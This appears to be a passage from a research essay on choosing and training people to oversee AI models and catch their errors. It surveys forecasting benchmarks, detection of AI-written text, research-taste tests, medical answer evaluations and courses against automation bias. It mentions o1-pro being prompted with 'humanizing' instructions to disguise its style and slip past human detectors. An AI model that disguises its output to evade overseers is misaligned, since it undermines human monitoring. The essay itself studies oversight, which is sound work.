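The number of questions makes a large difference. Mellers and colleagues report a consistency of 0.88 for scores over 199 questions. This figure, called Cronbach's alpha, estimates how strongly people's scores would correlate with their scores on another set of similar questions. If *r* is the average correlation between scores on two questions, a test with *k* questions has a consistency of

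*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A consistency of 0.88 over 199 questions implies that *r* is about 0.036. The formula then gives a consistency of 0.79 for 100 questions, 0.48 for 25 and 0.27 for ten, so a ten-question test of this kind would mostly measure luck. Cooke's seed questions may be more reliable, because three quantiles give more information than a single probability and panels often include a few people who are extremely overconfident. But the formula helps explain why the ice sheet experts' weights changed so much when three seed questions were left out.

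Cooke's panels have the advantage when qualified people are scarce. There may not be 3,000 ice-sheet experts in the world, let alone 3,000 willing to take a test. The Forecasting Proficiency Test borrows from both traditions. Participants give quantiles, as they do on Cooke's panels, but they are ordinary people tested in large numbers.

### From accuracy to catch rate

Skill at judging uncertain questions is real and lasting, and a good test can find much of it, which is encouraging for oversight. But the Good Judgment Project ranked people by their accuracy relative to other people, and an overseer has to be right where a model is wrong. Whether top forecasters are still more accurate than models is a separate question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) discusses a July 2026 report that models have matched superforecasters.

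Some tournament scores come closer to a catch rate than plain accuracy does. Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question, which gives extra credit for being right when most people are wrong. With simple right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer scores 0.33 points if 90 percent of people got the question right, and 3 points if only 10 percent did. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe contribution scores, which measure how much adding a person improves a crowd's combined forecast. Both scores compare a person with a crowd, though, so they would identify good overseers only to the extent that the model makes the same mistakes as the crowd.

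If a model had answered the same questions, an organisation could directly calculate the share of the model's errors that each forecaster catches, but this would take many more questions than measuring accuracy does. Of the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts, 86 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. A model that accurate would make about 14 errors in 100 questions. Someone who truly catches half of such errors could easily catch anywhere from 25 to 75 percent of those 14. A year-long tournament that measures accuracy quite well would therefore be a poor guide to who catches the most errors.

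## At what do selected people still outdo models?

An overseer can be less accurate than a model and still catch many of its errors, as overseer Y did. But people who are more accurate than the model are certain to catch some. If people are right on a share *h* of the items and a model is right on a share *m*, they catch at least (*h* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of its errors. For example, people who score 90 percent where a model scores 80 must catch at least half of its errors, however much their own errors overlap with the model's. When people and the model are equally accurate, this minimum is zero, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the people would be useful.

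Skilled people used to outperform models at forecasting, recognising AI-written text, judging research proposals and answering medical questions, but they no longer do at some of these tasks.

### Forecasting

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "dataset questions" about series such as share prices or conflict deaths, and half "market questions" taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

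AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system had moved ahead on market questions, which the institute put more weight on and which often need judgment about one-off events. Brier Index scores are 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

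| Market questions only | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The April scores for people and AI come from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, and the other figures come from Dominus. The superforecasters' score fell 4.7 points without any change in their forecasts, because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far and the newer ones were harder. The market price is a steadier reference, and comparing Brier scores against it shows that the AI systems really did improve. The best AI system went from about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better, while the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on both dates.

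It is much less clear whether the best of them is now better than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, meaning that a gap as large as the one observed between it and the superforecasters could easily arise by chance between two equally good forecasters. But this is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions. Their true advantage over the market could plausibly be anything from 0.002 to 0.035.

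### Is the comparison fair to the superforecasters?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that all of ForecastBench's human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one round, mostly alone and with little chance to update. ForecastBench averaged about eight forecasters per question, while Good Judgment's paying clients usually get at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their answers. Working under conditions like these seems to have produced over a third of the superforecasters' lead in the original tournament, so the benchmark probably understates what they can do as a team. For choosing overseers, though, a person working alone and answering once is the more realistic comparison.

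Developers can also keep entering new systems, while the superforecasters entered only once. By August, 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, had enough resolved market questions to be analysed, and the best of several hundred scores is usually partly due to luck. Developers also now know which data series the dataset questions use and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters had no such advance knowledge.

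The mix of questions also limits what the result covers. Some market questions are close to dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says that few market questions resemble those its clients ask, which concern new situations with sparse data. However, the company has a commercial interest in the kinds of questions the benchmark leaves out, and reports only a small sample of its own comparisons on them.

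Its most damaging objection is that models may be copying the market price. ForecastBench supplies that price with each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

### Does anyone beat the market?

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the supplied price unchanged would score 70.9 on the index in August. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50 percent. They scored 68.1 when given the price, which is lower than the price alone, so their adjustments to it made the forecasts worse.

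In a stricter test, 442 of the 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which ForecastBench showed to nobody and which was more accurate than the price forecasters had been given from ten days earlier. Dominus describes the result as failing to beat the price they were handed, which understates how hard the test was.

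Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024, but less well for Cassi's system, which drew attention because of its high score on this same leaderboard. The evidence that Cassi's system beats the market is therefore weaker than its p-value suggests.

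The supplied price matters for oversight in a way that the ranking doesn't, because two judges who start from the same price will tend to be wrong together when the market is wrong. That is when a client most needs one of them to object. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some of their written reasons rely on it. One superforecaster thought the market's 36 percent was "about right".

A *Financial Times* test, which Good Judgment summarises, suggests that superforecasters sometimes depart from the market where an AI system doesn't. The test compared their forecasts of US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did no better than the market, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, the market in the low 90s and the AI at one point below 90. But all three correctly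 considered a cut more likely than not. A better example is from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures markets shifted towards predicting no further rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. An AI system that follows the market would presumably have made the same mistake as the market, though this is a single episode that the forecasters' own company selected.

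Other forecasting contests are also close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that in July 2026 the best AI systems would score about 31 on a scale where Metaculus's professional forecasters score 36. AI systems gain about 0.9 points a month, so at that rate they would catch up around the end of the year. In Metaculus's spring tournament, people took the top two places and an AI system came third. Midway through the summer tournament, that system was 40th, and only two of the ten best people from spring were still in the top ten. Each tournament has about fifty questions, so luck decides much of the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should replace the 2024 baseline.

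### Recognising AI-written text

Selected people were far better than unselected ones at detecting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first gave five freelancers 60 articles, half written by GPT-4o and half by journalists. Four of the freelancers never used language models for writing. They flagged 57 percent of the AI articles and about as many of the human ones, which is no better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, was almost perfect.

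The researchers then found four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well. Together the five frequent users detected 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of the human ones, without training or feedback. The sample was only nine people, but work background predicted skill in all four new people, whereas credentials and reputation did not predict it in Cooke's panels.

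The five then judged another 240 articles. The AI-written half came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and from OpenAI's o1-pro with and without "humanizing" instructions meant to disguise its style. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once, though individual results varied much more.

| Person | GPT-4o articles detected | Disguised o1-pro articles detected | Human articles wrongly flagged, all rounds |
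|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Person 3 passed the GPT-4o test easily but later missed every disguised article, having relied too much on signs of informality. Person 2 relied on words that AI overuses but did not know which ones Claude overuses, and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in that round. An employer who had hired either of them based on the GPT-4o test would have had no warning of these errors.

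The panel's majority vote withstood these failures because the other members relied on different clues. If the five people's errors had been independent, their individual error rates would have produced about 1.3 wrong majority votes in 300, and the panel had one. A single wrong vote can't rule out some overlap, but their errors seem to overlap far less than those of Kohli's nine models, which were equivalent to about two independent judges.

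The panel was also right on most of the articles that machines got wrong. The strongest version of Pangram, the best commercial detector, got about five articles wrong, and the five people must have been right on at least four of those. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o who had written each article, it got about 53 wrong, and the panel was right on at least 52 of them. Russell and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4o the experts' skill with a guide compiled from the experts' explanations, but the model still caught only one of the 30 disguised articles.

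These are the highest catch rates in any of the studies so far, but they are for detecting AI authorship rather than factual mistakes. An AI-written article can be accurate throughout, and the clues that gave it away, such as the word "testament" or a vaguely optimistic ending, are no evidence of a factual mistake. Daily contact with a model's prose evidently teaches people to recognise its style, but the study did not test whether it also teaches them what kinds of mistakes the model tends to make. The models also all date from 2024, so people who learned to recognise their writing may do worse with current models.

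### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reported that experienced researchers were clearly better than models at judging ideas for AI safety research. The test is to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. The researchers were right on 77 percent of the pairs, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, on 60 percent. By the formula above, the researchers would be right on at least 43 percent of the pairs that Fable 5 gets wrong.

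Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, four researchers to each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as the right answer. The 77 percent is how often the scores from the other discussion pair favored the same proposal.

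So the answer key is itself expert preference. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced more. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it with probability *p*, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77

This gives *p* = 0.87, higher than the agreement rate. But these researchers came from the same two programmes and may share mistaken tastes. In that case they could agree 77 percent of the time while being right much less often, and a model that didn't share their mistakes would score as wrong.

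The high agreement also depended on heavy filtering. Before discussion, researchers agreed 53 percent of the time across all confidence levels, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement was clearly higher only for strongly confident judgments, at 68 percent, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. The models had no partner to point out a misreading, so the comparison is between a model working alone and people who had talked to a colleague.

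Much of Fable 5's deficit comes from the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It scored 69 percent on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions, so to average 60 percent overall it must have scored only about 23 percent on the 18, far worse than guessing. The instructions told judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs. On the other 74, the researchers' lead is about ten points, roughly the margin of error on a single model's score.

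General ability does not guarantee a good score, though. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. There were too few pairs to rank the models against one another, but the scores show no sign of the rapid progress seen elsewhere.

### Models trained on publication decisions

A study with a much larger answer key found the opposite. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced recent management papers to short pitches of their question and theory, and asked which of four journal tiers had published each one. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

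| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models in March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on past publications | 59.2% |

The experts beat the general-purpose models, but not a small model trained on 4,479 earlier pitches labelled with the tier of the journal that published them. The small model has four billion parameters and took about one hour to train on one graphics processor. The experts' majority vote leaves out 31 of the 120 pitches because the experts tied on them.

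The journal a paper appeared in is an imperfect measure of how good its idea was. Editors see methods and results, which the pitches left out, so the experts had to guess the editors' decisions with less information. The trained model had thousands of examples of those decisions. It may have learned what good research looks like, or which topics and phrasings the top journals favour, and we can't tell which from this score. A version trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the new ones. It rated too many of them exceptional because top journals have become harder to get into.

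The four tiers also made the untrained models look worse than they are. When asked which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, leading models without special training were right 74 to 79 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. A larger model trained on past publications was right 84 percent of the time. The untrained models could evidently tell better pitches from worse ones but misjudged the boundaries between tiers. One of them put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier. The experts had some of the same trouble, agreeing moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the tier.

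The experts' career stage, familiarity with the topic and confidence all failed to predict their accuracy, so nothing Gong and colleagues recorded about them would have helped an employer choose between them. The trained models, however, were more confident when they were right. On the tenth of pitches they were most confident in, they were right about 95 percent of the time, averaged over eight social sciences.

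### Medical answers

In medicine, the useful comparison is between a model's answer and a doctor's edited version of it, because editing is close to what an overseer does. OpenAI made this comparison in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. It built the set with 262 doctors from 60 countries, who wrote criteria for a good answer. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers against those criteria.

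According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors improved answers from the September 2024 models by editing them. Doctors who wrote answers unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, the newest models outscored the doctors, and the doctors' edits no longer improved the answers.

The format explains part of this. Doctors seldom write long chat replies, and an answer loses marks for missing a point on the list, even if a busy doctor would have left that point out on purpose. The scorer was also one of OpenAI's own models, although its scores matched doctors' judgments about as well as doctors' matched one another's.

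The doctors may have caught some errors even though the average score didn't change. If they corrected a dangerous statement in one answer in twenty and cut something useful from others, the gains and losses could cancel out. The comparison reports total scores, but an overseer's catch rate and false override rate would be more informative. Physicians' errors differed enough from models' in Zöller and colleagues' study that doctors may still be able to catch some of the models' errors.

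Selected people are most likely to outdo models where models give their worst answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance in HealthBench's repeated tests dropped by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A doctor who checked only for those failures might add more than one who polished every answer. These were the models of spring 2025, and newer ones may fail elsewhere.

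### How fast the leads closed, and what is left

In medicine, doctors could improve on some models but not on models from seven months later. In forecasting, an AI system first passed the superforecasters' market score on 29 June 2026, eleven weeks after Good Judgment had described their 4.5-point lead as striking.

Models have made a similar jump in designing research studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders blindly compared each proposal with a condensed version of a paper by James Snyder, a leading political scientist. They preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time, but nearly all of the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) found a similar pattern in AI research, testing how well models choose experiments and draw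 conclusions from them. The best model matched the top experts' results using 2.3 times less compute for its experiments (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, models' skill had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Models still mostly lost to Snyder on whether the question was worth asking. People also lead in TASTE, and in both cases there is no outcome to check the judgment against. Hall and Myers found that their human graders did not consistently agree about which question was better. Such a lead may mean that people see something models miss, or only that people prefer what others in their field would propose.

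Humans have also lost their lead in AI safety work where researchers can measure the outcome. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in models, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not help.

People also still outdo models in some ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest available, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This result is more encouraging for oversight than one from a preference test, because an employer who can explain why work falls short can also check whether a candidate overseer notices the problem.

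The leads that rest on preference are hard to use for selecting overseers, because Cooke's method, tournaments and catch rates all need items with known answers, which these fields lack. An organisation could collect several thousand expert decisions and treat them as the answers, as Gong and colleagues did with journals. That would give it enough items to test people properly, but the same items could also train a model, and in management a cheap model trained on such a set overtook the experts. Keeping the items private delays this. Baig and colleagues share TASTE only with safety researchers who ask for it, and Sherburn does not release the TasteVal tasks at all.

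## Can training make people better at catching model errors?

Selection only finds people who already have the skill, and there may not be many of them. The five heavy ChatGPT users who spotted nearly every AI-written article had learned to do so at work, without a teacher. People can evidently learn to recognise some features of a model's output, and a course might teach them faster. The course would only be useful if it raised their sensitivity (d′) rather than just making them more suspicious.

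The narrowest courses teach the flaws of one kind of output, and the broadest teach habits of reasoning that should help with everything.

### Five minutes on fake faces

*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 664 volunteers on faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. Of these, 283 were super-recognisers, people who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on at least three face recognition tests. The other 381 were ordinary volunteers.

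In the first experiment, people saw one face at a time and said whether it was real. Some first took a course of about five minutes. It showed them flaws in a few fake faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then had them practice on ten faces with feedback after each answer.

| Group | Fake faces detected | Real faces called fake (estimate) | Sensitivity (d′) |
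|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 |

The third column is a rough calculation from the average sensitivity and response bias of each group.

Untrained ordinary people did worse than guessing at telling generated faces from real ones, because the generated faces looked more real to them. Five minutes of training only brought them up to the level of guessing. Super-recognisers started at that level, and the training took them well above it, so only people who were both selected and trained did better than guessing.

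Without training, super-recognisers scored 0.51 points higher on sensitivity than ordinary people. Training raised ordinary people's scores by 0.42 points. Trained super-recognisers scored 1.23 points higher than untrained ordinary people, somewhat more than the sum of the two effects, though the excess could be chance. Gray and colleagues think the effects add up because they come from different cues. Teaching people about flaws in the image helped super-recognisers no less than it helped others, whereas it should have helped them less if they had already been relying on those flaws.

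Gray and colleagues recruited new volunteers for the trained groups instead of assigning people to training at random. The trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests, so they were unlikely to have been better to begin with. Training helped less when participants saw a real and a fake face side by side. Untrained super-recognisers were correct 54 percent of the time and trained ones 64 percent, while ordinary people scored 42 percent without training and 48 percent with it. Guessing would score 50 percent.

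*Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a randomised experiment with 184 people, found a much smaller benefit. Participants who received a short training session were 2.79 percentage points more accurate than those who did not. They got better at detecting fake faces but worse at recognising real ones, so part of the change was probably a greater tendency to call any face fake.

### How long do the cues last?

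Gray and colleagues expect such courses to help less as generators improve and leave fewer flaws. There are already signs of this. Untrained super-recognisers beat chance in an earlier study on faces from StyleGAN2, the previous version of the generator, but not on faces from StyleGAN3. Research on morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces, suggests the same pattern. Training worked when the photos still had blurred hair and jawlines, but failed in another study where the researchers had removed such obvious flaws.

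A different type of generator may also leave different flaws. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025) collected about 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people on real photographs and images from diffusion models, a newer technique. People's accuracy depended on the type of flaw, the complexity of the scene and how long they could look. Kamali and colleagues also catalogued the flaws common in the generated images, but any course based on that catalogue would need updating when the generators change.

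The five-minute course also had no follow-up test, so it is unclear how much people would have remembered a month later, even if the generator had not changed. Gray and colleagues mention another course whose effect lasted at least 20 days.

### Teaching a language model's weak spots

People might catch more of a language model's errors if they learn which types of question it often gets wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo to answer a set of exam questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

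Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. But the study had no untrained group, and people may do better on a second look at the same questions even without training.

The lessons also made predictions less accurate in some subjects. The share of correct predictions rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 percent on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that people had apparently applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The figures for individual subjects are shaky because the 20 questions were spread over more than a dozen subjects. Still, an overseer who applies a lesson too broadly may trust the model where it is wrong.

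An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that the same descriptions did not make people more accurate when answering exam questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can know an answer is doubtful and still be unable to work out the right one. This is less of a problem for an overseer, who can object and leave the correction to somebody else.

A more serious limit is that such lessons can cover few of a model's errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and counted a skill as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. Five skills met this threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, and they accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2 percent of errors, so a person who learned that weakness perfectly would have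 had no warning of the rest.

As any model improves, fewer of its skills will have error rates above a fixed cut-off, so part of this difference comes from the definition. But lowering the cut-off would mean rejecting more correct answers. Even when one answer in three is wrong, an overseer who rejects every answer of that type rejects two correct answers for each error caught. When one in ten is wrong, the overseer rejects nine. For a strong model, knowing the type of question can help an overseer decide which answers to check more carefully, but it can't replace checking them.

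### Training in probability

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to a course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught general habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened in the past and averaging several estimates. The improvement that Chang and colleagues measured would lower a Brier score of 0.30 to about 0.27 or 0.28. If about half of the forecasters whom Mellers and colleagues studied had taken the course, the correlation between taking it and accuracy means that trained forecasters were more accurate by roughly a third of a standard deviation, a good result for a course that took less than an hour.

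In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) dispute what the course improved. They reanalysed 414,168 scores of 9,694 forecasters from the project's four-year tournament. The usual score averages a person's errors over the days since their first forecast on a question, so people can improve it by waiting until the answer is clearer. Schuler and colleagues prefer a score that weights errors more heavily as the question nears its end, when more information is available and mistakes are harder to excuse.

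Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the event then happens. One forecaster says 50 percent for the first five days and 90 percent for the last five, and another says 90 percent and then 50 percent. Both have an ordinary Brier score of 0.13. If the daily scores are weighted, with weights rising evenly from 1 on the first day to 10 on the last, the first forecaster scores 0.08 and the second 0.18. According to Schuler and colleagues, probability training and teamwork may both fail to improve foresight when it is measured this way.

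Schuler and colleagues recommend the new score partly because superforecasters do better on it than on the alternatives. But the project picked superforecasters by their ordinary scores, so their good results on the new score don't show that it measures skill better. The dispute also matters less for oversight than for forecasting, because an overseer gives a single verdict and there are no later days to weight.

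A larger gap in the evidence is that all of the improvement could have been on questions a model would have got right. The course might even make people's errors overlap more with models' errors, since models are trained on plenty of text recommending the same habits. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Training against bias

Other courses address particular faults of reasoning, such as confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. This is a danger for overseers, who may read a model's answer and then look for reasons it is right.

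Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people either play a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watch an instructional video. The game reduced the biases it covered by about a third immediately afterward and about a quarter at least two months later. The video reduced them by about a fifth both times.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training improves decisions or only teaches people to recognise that kind of test question. In the study, 290 graduate students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, without being told that it was related to the training. Some were trained before the case and some after, depending on their timetables. Those trained first were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior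 option that confirmation bias favours.

This is fairly good evidence that the benefits of a single training session can carry over to a problem that looks quite different. But the study used only one case, in a classroom, timetables did not assign students at random, and the case tested the same bias as the course. Looking for contrary evidence also helps overseers only if they can recognise it, and someone who shares the model's misconception may search carefully and find nothing wrong.

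### Teaching people about AI

Many organisations would start with AI literacy, which is general instruction in how models work, where they fail and how to use them. In a randomised test, a very short version did not make students less likely to over-rely on wrong advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. About half the students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction.

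| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction only | 44% | 19% | 0.73 |
| AI-literacy text | 51% | 37% | 0.37 |

The small rise in rejected wrong advice could easily be chance, but the rise in rejected right advice was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad, and perhaps worse, though 36 students are too few to be sure. Students who took longer to decide also tended to reject more advice, both right and wrong. Rejecting wrong advice did not help students much either, since across both groups they found the right answer themselves on only 15 percent of the puzzles where ChatGPT was wrong.

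A longer course with practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Small groups predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer from a model, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not, solved science problems with a model's help. The researchers had made half of the suggested prompts too vague.

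Trained pupils accepted 51.5 percent of the vague prompts, while untrained pupils accepted 66.7 percent. The two groups accepted good prompts about equally often. After accepting a vague prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for untrained pupils. Trained pupils also judged the model's answers more accurately, but their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3 for untrained pupils.

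The timetable determined which whole classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if these were weaker pupils, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Pupils' descriptions of their attitudes to AI and their own thinking habits had almost no correlation with their scores, so a questionnaire would not have shown who had benefited.

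Knowledge of AI can also come with overconfidence. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people using ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who considered themselves more AI literate were more overconfident.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested people with much more training. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

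Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20.

The trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable to bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken it, and untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians and give everyone the same flawed advice, as Puppart and Aru did with their students.

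The 14 points are also an average over six cases, only three of which had bad advice. If the planted errors did not affect the other three, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 54 to 62 percent of the cases with bad advice, compared with 90.5 percent for colleagues with good advice. That range is an estimate of their catch rate, but it includes physicians who never saw the bad advice, since only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

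The comparison group received correct advice, so some of the gap may come from help that the other physicians did not get rather than harm from being misled. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included such a group when it randomly assigned trained physicians in Pakistan to either a language model plus the usual resources or the usual resources alone. Of the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4 percent and those without it scored 42.6 percent.

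Even physicians with partly flawed advice scored much higher than physicians with none in the companion trial, but this comparison is fair only if the two trials' cases were equally hard. Physicians with access to the model scored 13 points lower in the companion trial than physicians with error-free advice did in the other trial, so the companion trial's cases may have been harder.

The companion trial found a larger benefit from a language model than an earlier trial that had no training course, but differences in country, cases and model could explain the contrast as well as the course could. The earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared 50 American physicians with and without a model. Those with it scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment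 of Medical AI*. Without help, the American physicians scored far higher than those in the companion trial, which left them less to gain. Both groups in the companion trial had taken the training, so comparing them can't show its effect.

Higher scores with a model's help are weak evidence of good oversight. In the companion trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. A course that taught physicians to copy all of the model's answers would have raised their scores in that trial but lowered them in the trial with planted errors. Training people to use a model and training them to catch its mistakes can have opposite effects, so an employer needs a test that includes wrong advice to know which of the two a course has taught. Trained physicians can still benefit from help while making a decision, such as the case-by-case warnings that raised scores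 by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### When should training work?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people can learn to make reliable judgments from experience only when the situation contains cues that reliably go with the outcome, and when they get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein agreed on this even though Kahneman was known for studying how intuition goes wrong and Klein for studying firefighters and others whose intuition often goes right.

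The results above fit this fairly well. The five-minute course on faces had visible cues and immediate feedback, and the French workshop let pupils see what a bad prompt produced. The Estonian students read a text without any practice and learned mainly to distrust. But these studies differ in many other ways, and none deliberately varied cues or feedback.

Cues are the harder condition to meet, because each new model can change them, as Claude did for the expert reader who relied on overused words. If a company replaces its model every few months, lessons about that model's quirks may become outdated before they have been useful enough to justify the training. Knowledge of the subject lasts longer. A programmer who understands why a piece of code is unsafe can object to it no matter which model wrote it.

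How soon overseers find out whether their judgments were right, if they ever do, depends on the work. A programmer can run a test and know within seconds, while a reviewer of research proposals may never find out. Ordinary work can also give lopsided feedback. If an overseer wrongly disputes a correct answer, a colleague will probably complain the same day, but a missed error may stay hidden for months, so someone who learns only from complaints will learn to object less.

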